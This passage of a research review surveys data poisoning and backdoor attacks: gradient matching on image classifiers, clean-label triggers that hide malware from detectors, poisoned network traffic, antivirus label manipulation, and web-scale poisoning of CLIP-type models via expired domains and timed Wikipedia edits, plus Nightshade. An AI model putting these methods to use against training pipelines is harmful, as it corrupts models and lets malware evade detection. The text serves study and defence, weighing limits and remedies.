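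Let g be the gradient of the loss on the otter with the wrong label, and h the gradient of the loss on the training data. A small training step of size α changes the loss on the mislabelled otter by about

−α‖g‖‖h‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between g and h. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, ordinary training also teaches the network the attacker's answer. The attacker therefore adjusts the poisoned images to make the angle between their combined gradient and g as small as possible.

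The attacker makes this adjustment using only one trained network. The gradients will differ in the victim's network and change during training, so they may not stay aligned. In the training run that Geiping and colleagues measured, the average alignment stayed positive throughout. A network trained on clean data moved away from the wrong answer instead.

Developers often flip and crop images at random during training, which can spoil the poison's carefully adjusted pixels. Geiping and colleagues simulated these changes while making the poison. This raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33% to 91% with 1% of the images poisoned. In a comparison using the same framework, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, a widely used type of network, and feature collision about 1% of the time.

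On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded in 80% of cases with a poison rate of only 0.05%. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. But Geiping and colleagues tested only ten cases and trained one network for each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, and all the poisoned images in each case came from one class. The attacker therefore controlled about half of that class, which would be hard to achieve with pictures collected from many websites.

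They also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers on customers' data without revealing the details of the network. They uploaded a dataset containing poisoned images of Labradors and trained the classifier five times. The service ranked "Labrador" among its five most likely answers for the otter every time, but put it first only once. The test covered a single target, allowed pixel changes of up to 32, and used a poison rate of 0.1%, or about as many images as an entire class. It shows that the poison could influence such a service, but not that it could do so reliably.

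### Comparing attacks under the same conditions

Researchers had tested these attacks on different networks, with different amounts of data and different limits on how much an image could change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated four attacks in conditions close to the original experiments, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials for each test, usually choosing the target and class at random.

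Two of the attacks were feature collision and convex polytope, and the others were backdoors that do not need wrong labels. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters a correctly labelled image to make its subject harder to recognise and then adds the trigger, which makes the network more likely to rely on the trigger. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the training images do not visibly contain the trigger. The attacker uses feature collision to give an ordinary-looking image an internal representation in the network similar to that of a picture from another class with the trigger added.

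The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Change from the original conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| More typical training methods | 51% | Under 20% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
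| Network first trained on different data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Type of network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Two figures match the first row because the original conditions already included the change. Convex polytope used ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor was tested on a different type of network from the one used to make the poison. The "more typical training methods" included random flips and crops.

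Each attack failed under at least one realistic change, though not always the same one. Some of the supposedly clean images were also obviously altered. Feature collision made one picture of a cat unrecognisable.

The poison rate was a poor basis for comparing attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while increasing the training data from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. An experiment at only one of these sizes could have made either attack look much stronger than the other, depending on the size chosen.

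They then tested six attacks under common rules. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time on average and none of the others exceeded 3%. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, the type of network used to make the poison, but only 8% of the time on an older design called VGG11.

In tests that retrained only the last layer, the strongest attack was bullseye polytope, a version of convex polytope designed to keep the target at the centre of the poisoned images. It succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network and 8.5% when the attacker did not. It also beat gradient matching when networks were trained from scratch on a larger set of small photos, succeeding 44% of the time compared with 32%, although each attack was tried only 25 times.

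Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned whether an attacker could supply enough images. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and looked at the first 100 results. The most common source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of them. Someone who controlled one such source would have far less influence over a class than the attacker in the ImageNet experiment.

### Answers to the benchmark

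Part of this criticism no longer applies to better attacks. Geiping and colleagues made poison using six networks of three different types and tested it on an early version of the benchmark. It succeeded 41% of the time on average, and 35% of the time on VGG11. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly which network the victim uses, although every victim network in this test had a design that was also used to make the poison.

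Most clean-label attacks aim at one exact image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, the feature collision attack succeeded only 7% of the time and the convex polytope attack 40%. A car or a face looks slightly different in every photo, so an attack prepared for one photo may fail on the next.

Some later attacks on models that handle both images and text extend the idea behind feature collision from a single photo to a whole concept. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe one in which the attacker uses poisoned data to bring the model's representations of two concepts together. When a user shows the model a picture of the first concept, it writes about the second.

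Attacks remain difficult to compare. Cinà found that researchers were still comparing attacks that rested on quite different assumptions, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) re-examined how well targeted attacks work. Feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching are still standard test cases, and *SAGE* uses all three. Researchers also still study much simpler systems. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for instance, covers backdoors in classical models trained on small images of digits and clothing.

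The need for an exact target is less of an obstacle in malware detection, because a malware author can prepare an attack for one file and later send out that exact file.

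## Attacks on malware and network-traffic classifiers, 2018 to 2026

Backdoors suit malware authors because they can build the trigger into every program they release, whereas someone attacking a face-recognition system has to wear it in front of a camera. Getting the trigger into the training data with the label the attack needs is harder, because malware authors rarely control the labels.

### From submitted file to trained classifier

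A security company may need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train a malware classifier. According to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), companies often get them from public platforms such as VirusTotal, with labels based on antivirus engines' verdicts. They may add a smaller collection that their own staff have checked. Many products classify a program using only features they can read without running it, such as its size and text strings, so that they can block it before it starts.

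Malware keeps changing, so companies have to retrain their classifiers regularly on newly collected files. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that this gives attackers a chance to supply poisoned files. Checking the files is also expensive. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a dog, but Severi (2024) notes in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* that vetting programs takes expert analysts.

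An attacker can add a trigger to harmless programs and submit them for labeling by antivirus engines. The engines correctly label them as benign, and the classifier learns to treat the trigger as evidence that a program is harmless. The attacker later puts the same trigger into malware. The attacker starts with harmless programs because the engines would probably flag ordinary malware, which would then enter the training data with the correct label. This attack takes more work at first than altering one malicious file until it evades detection, but a single trigger can hide many malicious programs.

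Most researchers have tested such attacks on feature vectors, the lists of numbers that represent files, rather than on the files themselves. A researcher can write any number into a vector, but an attacker has to build a program that produces that number and still runs.

### Finding where a classifier is easily moved

To choose a trigger, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method for explaining a classifier's decisions. For each file, SHAP divides the classifier's score among the M features:

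score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is a baseline, and each other term is one feature's contribution. A positive contribution pushes the score towards "malware" and a negative one towards "benign". Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how strongly the classifier relies on that feature and in which direction the feature pushes the score.

An attacker can pick features that have a large influence overall, then give them values that are rare or that give the classifier little evidence either way. Suppose 200 training files have a certain value, and half of them are malicious. If the attacker adds 6,000 harmless files with that value, the malicious share falls from 50% to 1.6%. If 200,000 files had the value, again half of them malicious, the same 6,000 would lower the share only to 48.5%.

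These triggers are powerful but conspicuous, because once the attacker has set three or four features this way, no genuine file has the same combination of values. Severi and colleagues therefore designed a second strategy that builds the trigger from values that occur together in harmless programs. The attacker picks a common value that the classifier associates with harmless files, keeps only the files that have it, and chooses the next value from those. Hundreds or thousands of genuine programs may already contain the finished combination. The poisoned files blend in with them, but this also weakens the attack.

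The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset with features from 1.1 million Windows programs. Its training set has 600,000 labelled examples, half of them malicious, and each example has 2,351 features. A program counts as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it.

Severi and colleagues first gave the attacker full knowledge and let them change any feature. They attacked LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, by poisoning 6,000 examples, or 1% of the training data, with an eight-feature trigger. With the strongest trigger, the classifier missed more than 97% of the malicious samples that a clean model would have caught. Its accuracy on clean data changed by less than 0.1% on average. With a poison rate of 0.25%, the best attack still succeeded more than half the time. A neural network required larger triggers. The attack succeeded against it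 95% of the time with 32 features and 99% with 128.

### Success with fewer advantages

The attack succeeded much less often when Severi and colleagues assumed a more realistic attacker. The table shows how often malware with the trigger got past LightGBM.

| What the attacker has | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, any feature | 1% | Over 97% |
| A surrogate model, any feature | 1% | 82% |
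| Queries to the victim, 17 features | 1% | 55% |
| A surrogate model, 17 features | 1% | 45% |
| A surrogate model, 17 features, a fifth of the training data | 1% | 11% |
| The same | 4% | 40% |

The strategy and the size of the trigger also varied between rows, so the restrictions do not account for all the differences. For example, the last two rows use the less conspicuous kind of trigger.

The limit of 17 features comes from how EMBER represents programs. It creates 2,316 of its features by hashing, which converts information such as text strings into numbers that an attacker cannot easily control. Of the remaining 35, only 17 can change without affecting the others.

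Even the weakest attacker in the table knows which features the victim uses, which security companies usually keep secret.

The percentages in the table come from feature vectors. In a separate test, Severi and colleagues tried to add triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious Windows programs, then ran the modified programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing software. They couldn't modify some programs, mostly because the files were already larger than the trigger allowed. All the modified harmless programs kept their benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the modified malware still behaved maliciously. They estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless programs and 47% of the malicious ones. This is probably enough for an attack, since the attacker can choose which programs to use.

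They also edited real PDF files and then extracted the features again. With a poison rate of 1.5%, malicious PDFs with the trigger got past a random forest 79% of the time. The dataset had only 10,000 files, and results varied widely at lower poison rates. For Android apps, they changed feature vectors, using only features an attacker could add without breaking an app. That attack succeeded 57% of the time with a poison rate of 2%.

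### Protecting one family of malware

Yang and colleagues observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's programs but their own, so an attacker doesn't need a trigger that hides all malware. Programs by the same author tend to resemble each other, and the trigger in the researchers' attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, works only in combination with the features those programs share.

The attacker looks for a trigger m that minimises

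λ₁L_T + λ₂L_R + λ₃L_B + λ₄‖m‖₁

Each L is the loss on one group of programs after the attacker has added the trigger. L_T is low if the classifier accepts the attacker's own malware, L_R is low if it still detects everyone else's, and L_B is low if it still accepts harmless programs. The last term penalises large triggers, and the λs set the balance between the four goals. The best trigger depends on the poisoned model, which itself depends on the trigger, so the attacker's software alternates between improving the two.

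Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps, including malware from 400 families. The poison rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps. For the ten families they tried, 74% to 98% of the attacker's own samples got past the detector. The trigger also hid 9% to 66% of other malware, so it was much more selective for some families than for others.

They then considered how an attacker would build the trigger into an app. They extracted pieces of working code from harmless apps and found suitable code for 2,171 of the classifier's 10,000 features. Adding such code can also change features the attacker did not mean to change, and they included these side effects in their results. The table gives the share of triggered malware that got past the detector before and after these adjustments.

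| Family | Own malware, any feature | Other malware, any feature | Own malware, real code | Other malware, real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% | 93% | 13% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% | 79% | 4% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% | 92% | 42% |

With unrestricted features, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time for these three families when the defender had already trained on two-thirds of each family's samples with correct labels. Limiting the attacker to a tenth of the training data weakened some attacks more than others, with success rates of 95% for Mobisec and 49% for Tencentprotect.

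Jigsaw Puzzle's selective trigger was also much harder to detect. Yang and colleagues tested it with MNTD, a detector trained on thousands of clean and poisoned models to tell them apart. They measured how often MNTD ranked a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The rate was 92% for the less conspicuous attack by Severi and colleagues, but only 52% to 55% for Jigsaw Puzzle. This comparison favours Jigsaw Puzzle, because the other attack had a poison rate of 4% and targeted Windows software. But MNTD also scored 96% against an ordinary backdoor on the same Android data as Jigsaw Puzzle, so selectivity probably did help Jigsaw Puzzle avoid detection.

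### Millions of files to hide one

In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to protect a single malicious program from detection. Their attacker adds a trigger to the harmless programs that most resemble the malicious one, then adds the same trigger to the malicious program. The researchers repeated this for 23,400 malicious samples from EMBER, increasing the amount of poison until the detection rate fell below a set level.

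| Highest detection rate allowed | Poison rate needed for LightGBM | Poison rate needed for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

Complete success required roughly 45,000 to 52,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 600,000. Shapira and colleagues stated that an attacker uploading poisoned files directly would need a few million to be certain of success. They did not show how they reached this figure, but it is plausible. If the same rates hold for larger datasets, an attacker would need about 0.8 million files in a training set of 10 million and about 8 million in one of 100 million. Nobody has tested whether the number required for this attack grows in proportion to the data, and in some backdoor attacks the number barely grows.

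These rates are high partly because the attacker aimed never to be detected and used a trigger that could be added to working programs. Shapira and colleagues tested the attack on several real copies of the WannaCry ransomware. With 8% of the training data poisoned, the classifier missed every copy that contained the trigger. The classifier was, however, trained on EMBER, which supplies features rather than complete programs.

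Shapira and colleagues suggested that an attacker could upload the files through a large network of hijacked computers, or hide the trigger in a popular code library so that other developers would unknowingly include it in their programs. The second method would require far fewer uploads, but the attacker could no longer choose which programs carried the trigger. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that the attack was weaker when they picked the harmless files at random.

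### Strong triggers are easier to find

The choice of files was decisive in a more recent experiment. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of choosing values for a fixed set of trigger features. They attacked LightGBM classifiers trained on part of EMBER 2018 and on 64-bit Windows programs from its successor, EMBER 2024. The poison rate was 1%, or about 1,200 examples from EMBER 2018 and 2,080 from EMBER 2024.

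The next table shows the attack success rate for four of the methods. The last column gives the share of poisoned examples found by Isolation Forest, a program that looks for unusual data, when the attacker chose harmless files that resembled malware. The two figures in that column are for the older and the newer dataset.

| Trigger values | 2018, random files | 2018, malware-like files | 2024, random files | 2024, malware-like files | Poison found |
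|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 78% | 98% | 16% | 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Little influence on the score, often found together | 29% | 79% | 11% | 99% | 1%, 10% |
| High but not extreme | 46% | 94% | 10% | 93% | 6%, 29% |
| Typical combination in harmless files | 47% | 87% | 7% | 72% | 0%, 3% |

Rare values made the strongest trigger in most of these tests, but the filter found every poisoned example that contained them. A defender who removed those examples before training would stop the attack. The second and third methods were usually somewhat less successful but much more likely to go undetected. On the newer dataset, the second method was as successful as rare values, and the filter found only a tenth of its poisoned examples. Two other filters also found rare values much more easily.

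With randomly chosen files, none of the eight methods succeeded more than 18% of the time on the newer dataset. Utomo and colleagues did not determine why the older dataset was so much more vulnerable. The two datasets differ in their programs, features and number of examples.

Malware-like files probably work better because they lie closer to the decision boundary. An attacker who can measure this similarity may do very well, but measuring it requires a good idea of which features the victim's classifier uses. The results for random files better indicate what would happen if the trigger spread through a code library.

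Utomo and colleagues ran each test only three times, and some results varied a lot. The 79% in the table, for instance, has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. They worked only with feature vectors and did not build any programs.

### Poisoning records of network traffic

Classifiers that monitor networks often use summaries of connections instead of their contents. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers that use logs from Zeek, a popular monitoring tool. For each computer and port, the features summarise all connections within a 30-second window, including how many there were and how much data they carried.

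Turning a trigger into real traffic is difficult. The attacker can add connections but cannot remove the ones other software makes. Each new connection affects several features at once, and its properties must be consistent with one another, since many protocols use particular ports.

Severi and colleagues built their attack from connections in recorded malicious traffic. The attacker identifies the features that best distinguish malicious from harmless traffic, then finds a short run of real connections that gives those features suitable values. Software under the attacker's control repeats these connections, in the same order, alongside harmless traffic. If that traffic is still labeled harmless, the classifier learns to associate a pattern typical of malicious traffic with harmless activity.

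In the main test, the classifiers had to detect the Neris botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in traffic from a university. The attack on a model built from decision trees succeeded up to 70% of the time at a poison rate of 0.1%, and up to 95% at a rate of 1%. A neural network was generally more resistant. The average change in F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, was less than 0.037. Without poisoning, the tree model had an F1 of 0.959, so a fall of that size might go unnoticed.

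Severi and colleagues gave the attacker a small set of labelled traffic similar to the victim's. On average, a simple decision tree trained on that traffic identified useful features at least as well as SHAP did, so the attacker did not need to query the victim's classifier. Larger triggers tended to work better, but they also add more traffic for a defender to notice.

These experiments used real connection records but not a live network. They also depend on the poisoned traffic keeping its benign label even though it contains connections copied from malware. A monitoring system that already detects those connections might label the traffic as malicious, and the classifier would then learn to associate them with malware, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

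### Attacking the source of the labels

The trigger attacks assume that an attacker cannot change the labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that an attacker can sometimes change labels that come from antivirus engines.

Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, so their verdict may depend on a few bytes in a particular part of a file, whereas most classifiers combine information from the whole file. A small change can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the file's features. If a malicious file loses the pattern that an engine detects, the classifier receives an example that still looks like the original malware but has a benign label. Conversely, a harmless file that contains a suspicious pattern can acquire a malicious label, as happened to Microsoft in 2013.

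The attacker needs to see only the engines' verdicts, needs no knowledge of the classifier, and leaves the target files unchanged. Mislabeled copies of a malicious program can train the classifier to accept the original, and mislabeled copies of a harmless program can train it to block the original.

Yang and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier on a collection of 241,070 Windows files. They used 13 antivirus engines to imitate a service like VirusTotal, and chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets. The success rate, averaged over the eight classifiers, rose with the number of poisoned files, as the table shows.

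| Poisoned files per target | Poison rate per target | Malware accepted | Harmless files blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 54% | 58% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 97% | 88% | 92% |

The exact average in the last row is 92.08%. The poison rate of 0.06% is for each target, but Yang and colleagues attacked all 60 targets at once, so poisoned files made up 3.7% of the training data in total. They also attacked two targets separately, a copy of WannaCry and a program from Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 poisoned files for each, all eight classifiers misjudged both targets. A total poison rate of 0.06% can therefore be enough, though two targets are too few to establish how often.

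The poisoned models performed almost as well as clean ones on other files, with average F1 falling by at most 0.15 percentage points. At least 82% of the attacks still succeeded against six defences.

The test on VirusTotal itself gave less support for the attack. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless files and 30 altered malicious ones, along with the originals for comparison.

| Files | Average number of engines flagging the original | After alteration |
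|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 25.90 |
| Malicious | 52.40 | 29.43 |

Many researchers label a file as malicious if about ten or more engines flag it, so the altered harmless files could enter a training set with the wrong label. They would not have counted as malware in EMBER, which required 40 engines to flag a file. The altered malware was still far from getting a benign label. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the attack on harmless software than for the attack that hides malware.

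The rule for combining the 13 engines' results also made it hard to disguise malware as benign but easier to get a harmless file labeled malicious. A file counted as benign only if no engine flagged it, so a single false alarm was enough for a malicious label. A service with more engines, or a developer who required more of them to agree, would change both results.

Yang and colleagues used real files throughout, from the engines' scans to feature extraction. The poisoned copies did not have to run, because a training system that reads only static features never executes them. The experiment did not include a company's data collection, which might reject near-duplicates, rescan files later or check where they came from. The targets also came from the test set, so the classifiers had not trained on those exact files with correct labels.

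Training data can also end up with wrong labels when no one attacks it. Malware authors modify programs to evade detectors, and a company that uses those detectors to label files may add the modified programs to its training data as benign. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, simulated this by extracting features from tens of thousands of modified malicious programs and mislabeling a chosen share of them.

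In one dataset, mislabelled examples making up 0.5% of the training data raised the share of modified malware that escaped detection from 26.1% to 92.8%, while F1 on ordinary files stayed at 0.996. That dataset contained only 17 malware families and many similar samples, and a classifier trained on it did badly on a more varied collection. On the more varied data, 72.9% of the modified malware escaped detection before poisoning, and mislabelled examples raised this share further.

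The same files improved detection when Košťál and Jureček labelled them correctly. In the first dataset, the files generally still helped when a tenth of the labels were wrong, but when a fifth or more were wrong, the classifier did worse than one trained without the files. A company that collects evasive malware to strengthen its detector therefore needs to label it without relying on the engines the malware was built to evade.

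## Training data taken from the open web, 2021 to 2026

By 2021, developers of image models were training on huge collections of web pictures and captions that no person had checked, whereas a security company that collects suspicious files scans them before training on them. Most earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled some of the training data. Researchers could test that assumption with web data, because anyone can publish a page and the lists of addresses that developers download from are often public.

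### Three pictures in three million

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models of the same type as CLIP, OpenAI's model for linking images with text. These models have two neural networks, one that produces internal representations of images and one that does so for captions. Training makes the representations of an image and a caption more similar if they appeared together on the web, and less similar if they did not. To classify a new image, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest.

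The attacker picks one image and adds copies of it to the training data with captions about something else, such as basketball. Training can fit these pairs by moving the image's embedding towards the captions' embeddings, as the attacker wants, or by moving the captions' embeddings towards the image's. Carlini and Terzis varied the captions so that moving the one image's embedding was the easier way to fit all the pairs.

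With three poisoned examples among 3 million, the model put the chosen image in the attacker's chosen class, one of 1,000, 40% of the time. With 15 among 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. A backdoor needed more examples. When Carlini and Terzis added a small patch to 300 of the 3 million images (0.01%), about half of their attempts to make the model misclassify images with the patch succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall noticeably.

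Adding clean data gave little protection. A backdoor planted with 300 poisoned images was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million, though one planted with 75 images weakened once the dataset passed a million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor than smaller ones.

Developers have good reasons to use unchecked data. Labelling ImageNet by hand cost an estimated several million dollars, and models trained on varied web data perform better on unfamiliar pictures. Automatic cleaning removes duplicates and obvious errors, but its designers did not build it to stop deliberate evasion. At the poison rates that earlier attacks on classifiers needed, an attacker would have had to alter about a million of CLIP's training images. Carlini and Terzis needed far fewer, but they put the poisoned images into the dataset themselves.

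### Pictures that change after the list is made

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could poison training data taken from the web. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. Each developer downloads the pictures later, and by then some have changed. If a website's owner has let its domain name lapse, someone else can buy the name and put a different picture at the listed address, while the caption in the dataset stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the pictures see different content.

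To estimate the cost, they looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and counted a domain as expired if every lookup failed. They then checked which expired names were for sale and ranked these by the number of images per dollar. The table gives results for five of the datasets, and the values in its last column are lower limits.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
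|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because its developers had spent nearly a year compiling it.

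An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and logged the requests. Over six months they identified more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker who cannot change the captions could still do harm. On a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced images whose domains were for sale, using 1,000 replacements (0.00025% of the data) for each of 20 targets. A model trained on this copy misclassified six of ten chosen images as intended, and caused an image generator's safety filter to flag nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. These rates are approximate because they come from a single model and few targets.

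A search for real attacks in two of the datasets found none. In Conceptual Captions, the new owner of one domain had replaced its pictures, but only with advertisements. The search of LAION-400M covered only a sample of its domains, so it could have missed a small attack.

The paper's reviewers objected that the method works only where developers omit standard checks on downloaded files. Carlini and colleagues replied that the developers of every large dataset released in the previous decade had omitted them. Both points are fair. The weakness was an ordinary gap in computer security, which made it cheap to exploit.

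### Edits that last long enough

Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. If an edit is in place when Wikipedia copies the article, it stays in that copy even after an editor removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues use the term frontrunning for an attacker's attempt to time an edit so that it is included in the copy.

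"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" (2023) estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of the articles in a published copy of English Wikipedia. A malicious edit fails if it comes after Wikipedia copies the article or if someone removes it before then, so the paper combined these two risks for every article. It used the public records of earlier copies to predict when Wikipedia would copy each article, usually to within about half an hour. It also measured how quickly editors had reversed other edits over 18 months, and found that about a third of reversals took more than an hour.

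That figure is a share of articles, not words, and it assumes that Wikipedia would not block an account or IP address making so many edits. Carlini and colleagues expected such blocks to keep a real attacker well below it. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts could raise the figure. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, with estimates of up to 25.3%.

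Wikipedia's share of the training data varies widely between models. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but Graf and colleagues put its share at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public training collection. If an attacker poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, the poisoned articles would make up about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. That could still be enough for some attacks on language models, which need only a few hundred documents.

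### What the remedies cost

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a hash for each image, so that developers can discard any download whose hash does not match. This would block split-view poisoning almost completely, as long as the original images were clean.

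Requiring images to match their original hashes shrinks the dataset, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who required matches would lose two-thirds of the dataset. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

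After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, maintainers published hashes for six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions. The researchers also added an optional check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. These counts date from 2024 at the latest, and because the checks were optional, the counts don't show how many developers were using them in 2026.

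Maintainers have also revised datasets for other reasons. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that the developers of LAION-5B withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and reissued it without the identified links in August 2024. Companies had trained commercial models on LAION-5B, although its creators advised against doing so without careful study.

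For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order. If copying took 24 hours and editors took 2.5 hours to notice a bad edit, about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe from an edit made at a random moment. Alternatively, Wikipedia could wait a day before publishing a copy and apply corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits removed from 50% to 90%. The copies would be slightly out of date, and subtle errors in rarely read articles could still get through. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia changed its procedure.

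Neither remedy works well for general web crawls, which have no trusted original and no editors. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker's comments could reach the training text through 0.13% of crawled pages. They multiplied three figures to get this estimate. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comment sections, 71.9% of simulated comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the language and quality filters. Text in online advertisements never reached the training data, because this type of crawler did not capture it. Graf and colleagues suggested removing comments before training or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, although developers would also lose useful discussions.

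### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Chicago, proposed poisoning as a way for artists to protect their work. It described software that alters pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word and might, for example, produce a cat when asked for a dog.

Nightshade extends the feature collision method from classifiers to image generators. It slightly alters a correctly captioned picture of a dog so that a neural network represents it like a typical picture of a cat. Shan and colleagues strengthened the effect by using captions that were mainly about dogs and aiming all the altered pictures at the same wrong concept. This made the pictures' effects on training more consistent than those of ordinary dog pictures, which vary so much that they partly cancel each other out.

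The tests of the attack covered four image generators: one trained from scratch on a million pictures and three existing models updated with 100,000 new ones. About 100 poisoned pictures were usually enough to corrupt a concept. Simply putting wrong captions on pictures took 500 to 1,000 of them and was easier to detect. The damage also spread to related words, so a model poisoned on "dog" had trouble with "puppy" and "husky".

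These numbers make an attack on a large company look easier than it probably is. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions in a popular dataset, so only about 100 of 100,000 new pictures would have it in their captions, roughly as many as the attacker added. In tests on the model trained from scratch, the attack needed about 2% as many poisoned pictures as there were clean pictures related to a concept, and the number needed rose in proportion to the clean data. If that relationship held for a model trained from scratch on 600 million pictures, the attacker would need at least 12,000 poisoned pictures for "dog". Rare subjects and the styles of lesser-known artists would need far fewer.

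Shan and colleagues also found that poisoning 250 concepts at once ruined a model's pictures of almost everything. The attack used 100 pictures per concept, or 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones. An uncoordinated group of artists would struggle to reach that share.

Several defences did poorly against Nightshade. One filter removed pictures that were unusually hard for the model to learn from, and another removed pictures that seemed not to match their captions. When set to discard 10% of clean pictures, each caught only 47% of the poisoned ones. Replacing all the captions with computer-written ones hardly helped. Shan and colleagues thought that a filter built to detect Nightshade might do better but did not test one.

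Nightshade's developers released it as an app, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. The downloads show that many artists were interested, but the evidence that Nightshade alters a model comes from models the developers trained or updated themselves.

### Poison Fountain

The Poison Fountain project launched in January 2026. According to Futurism, it tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect poisoned data that will damage the companies' models. A source told the technology site The Register that the project's members worked for major US AI companies.

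The organisers have published their aims and provided poisoned material. It is unknown how many websites took part, how much of the material passed companies' filters, or whether any company trained on it. No published test appears to have shown this material changing a model. Futurism wrote only that the project could in theory cause serious trouble if enough people joined.

### The Pravda network

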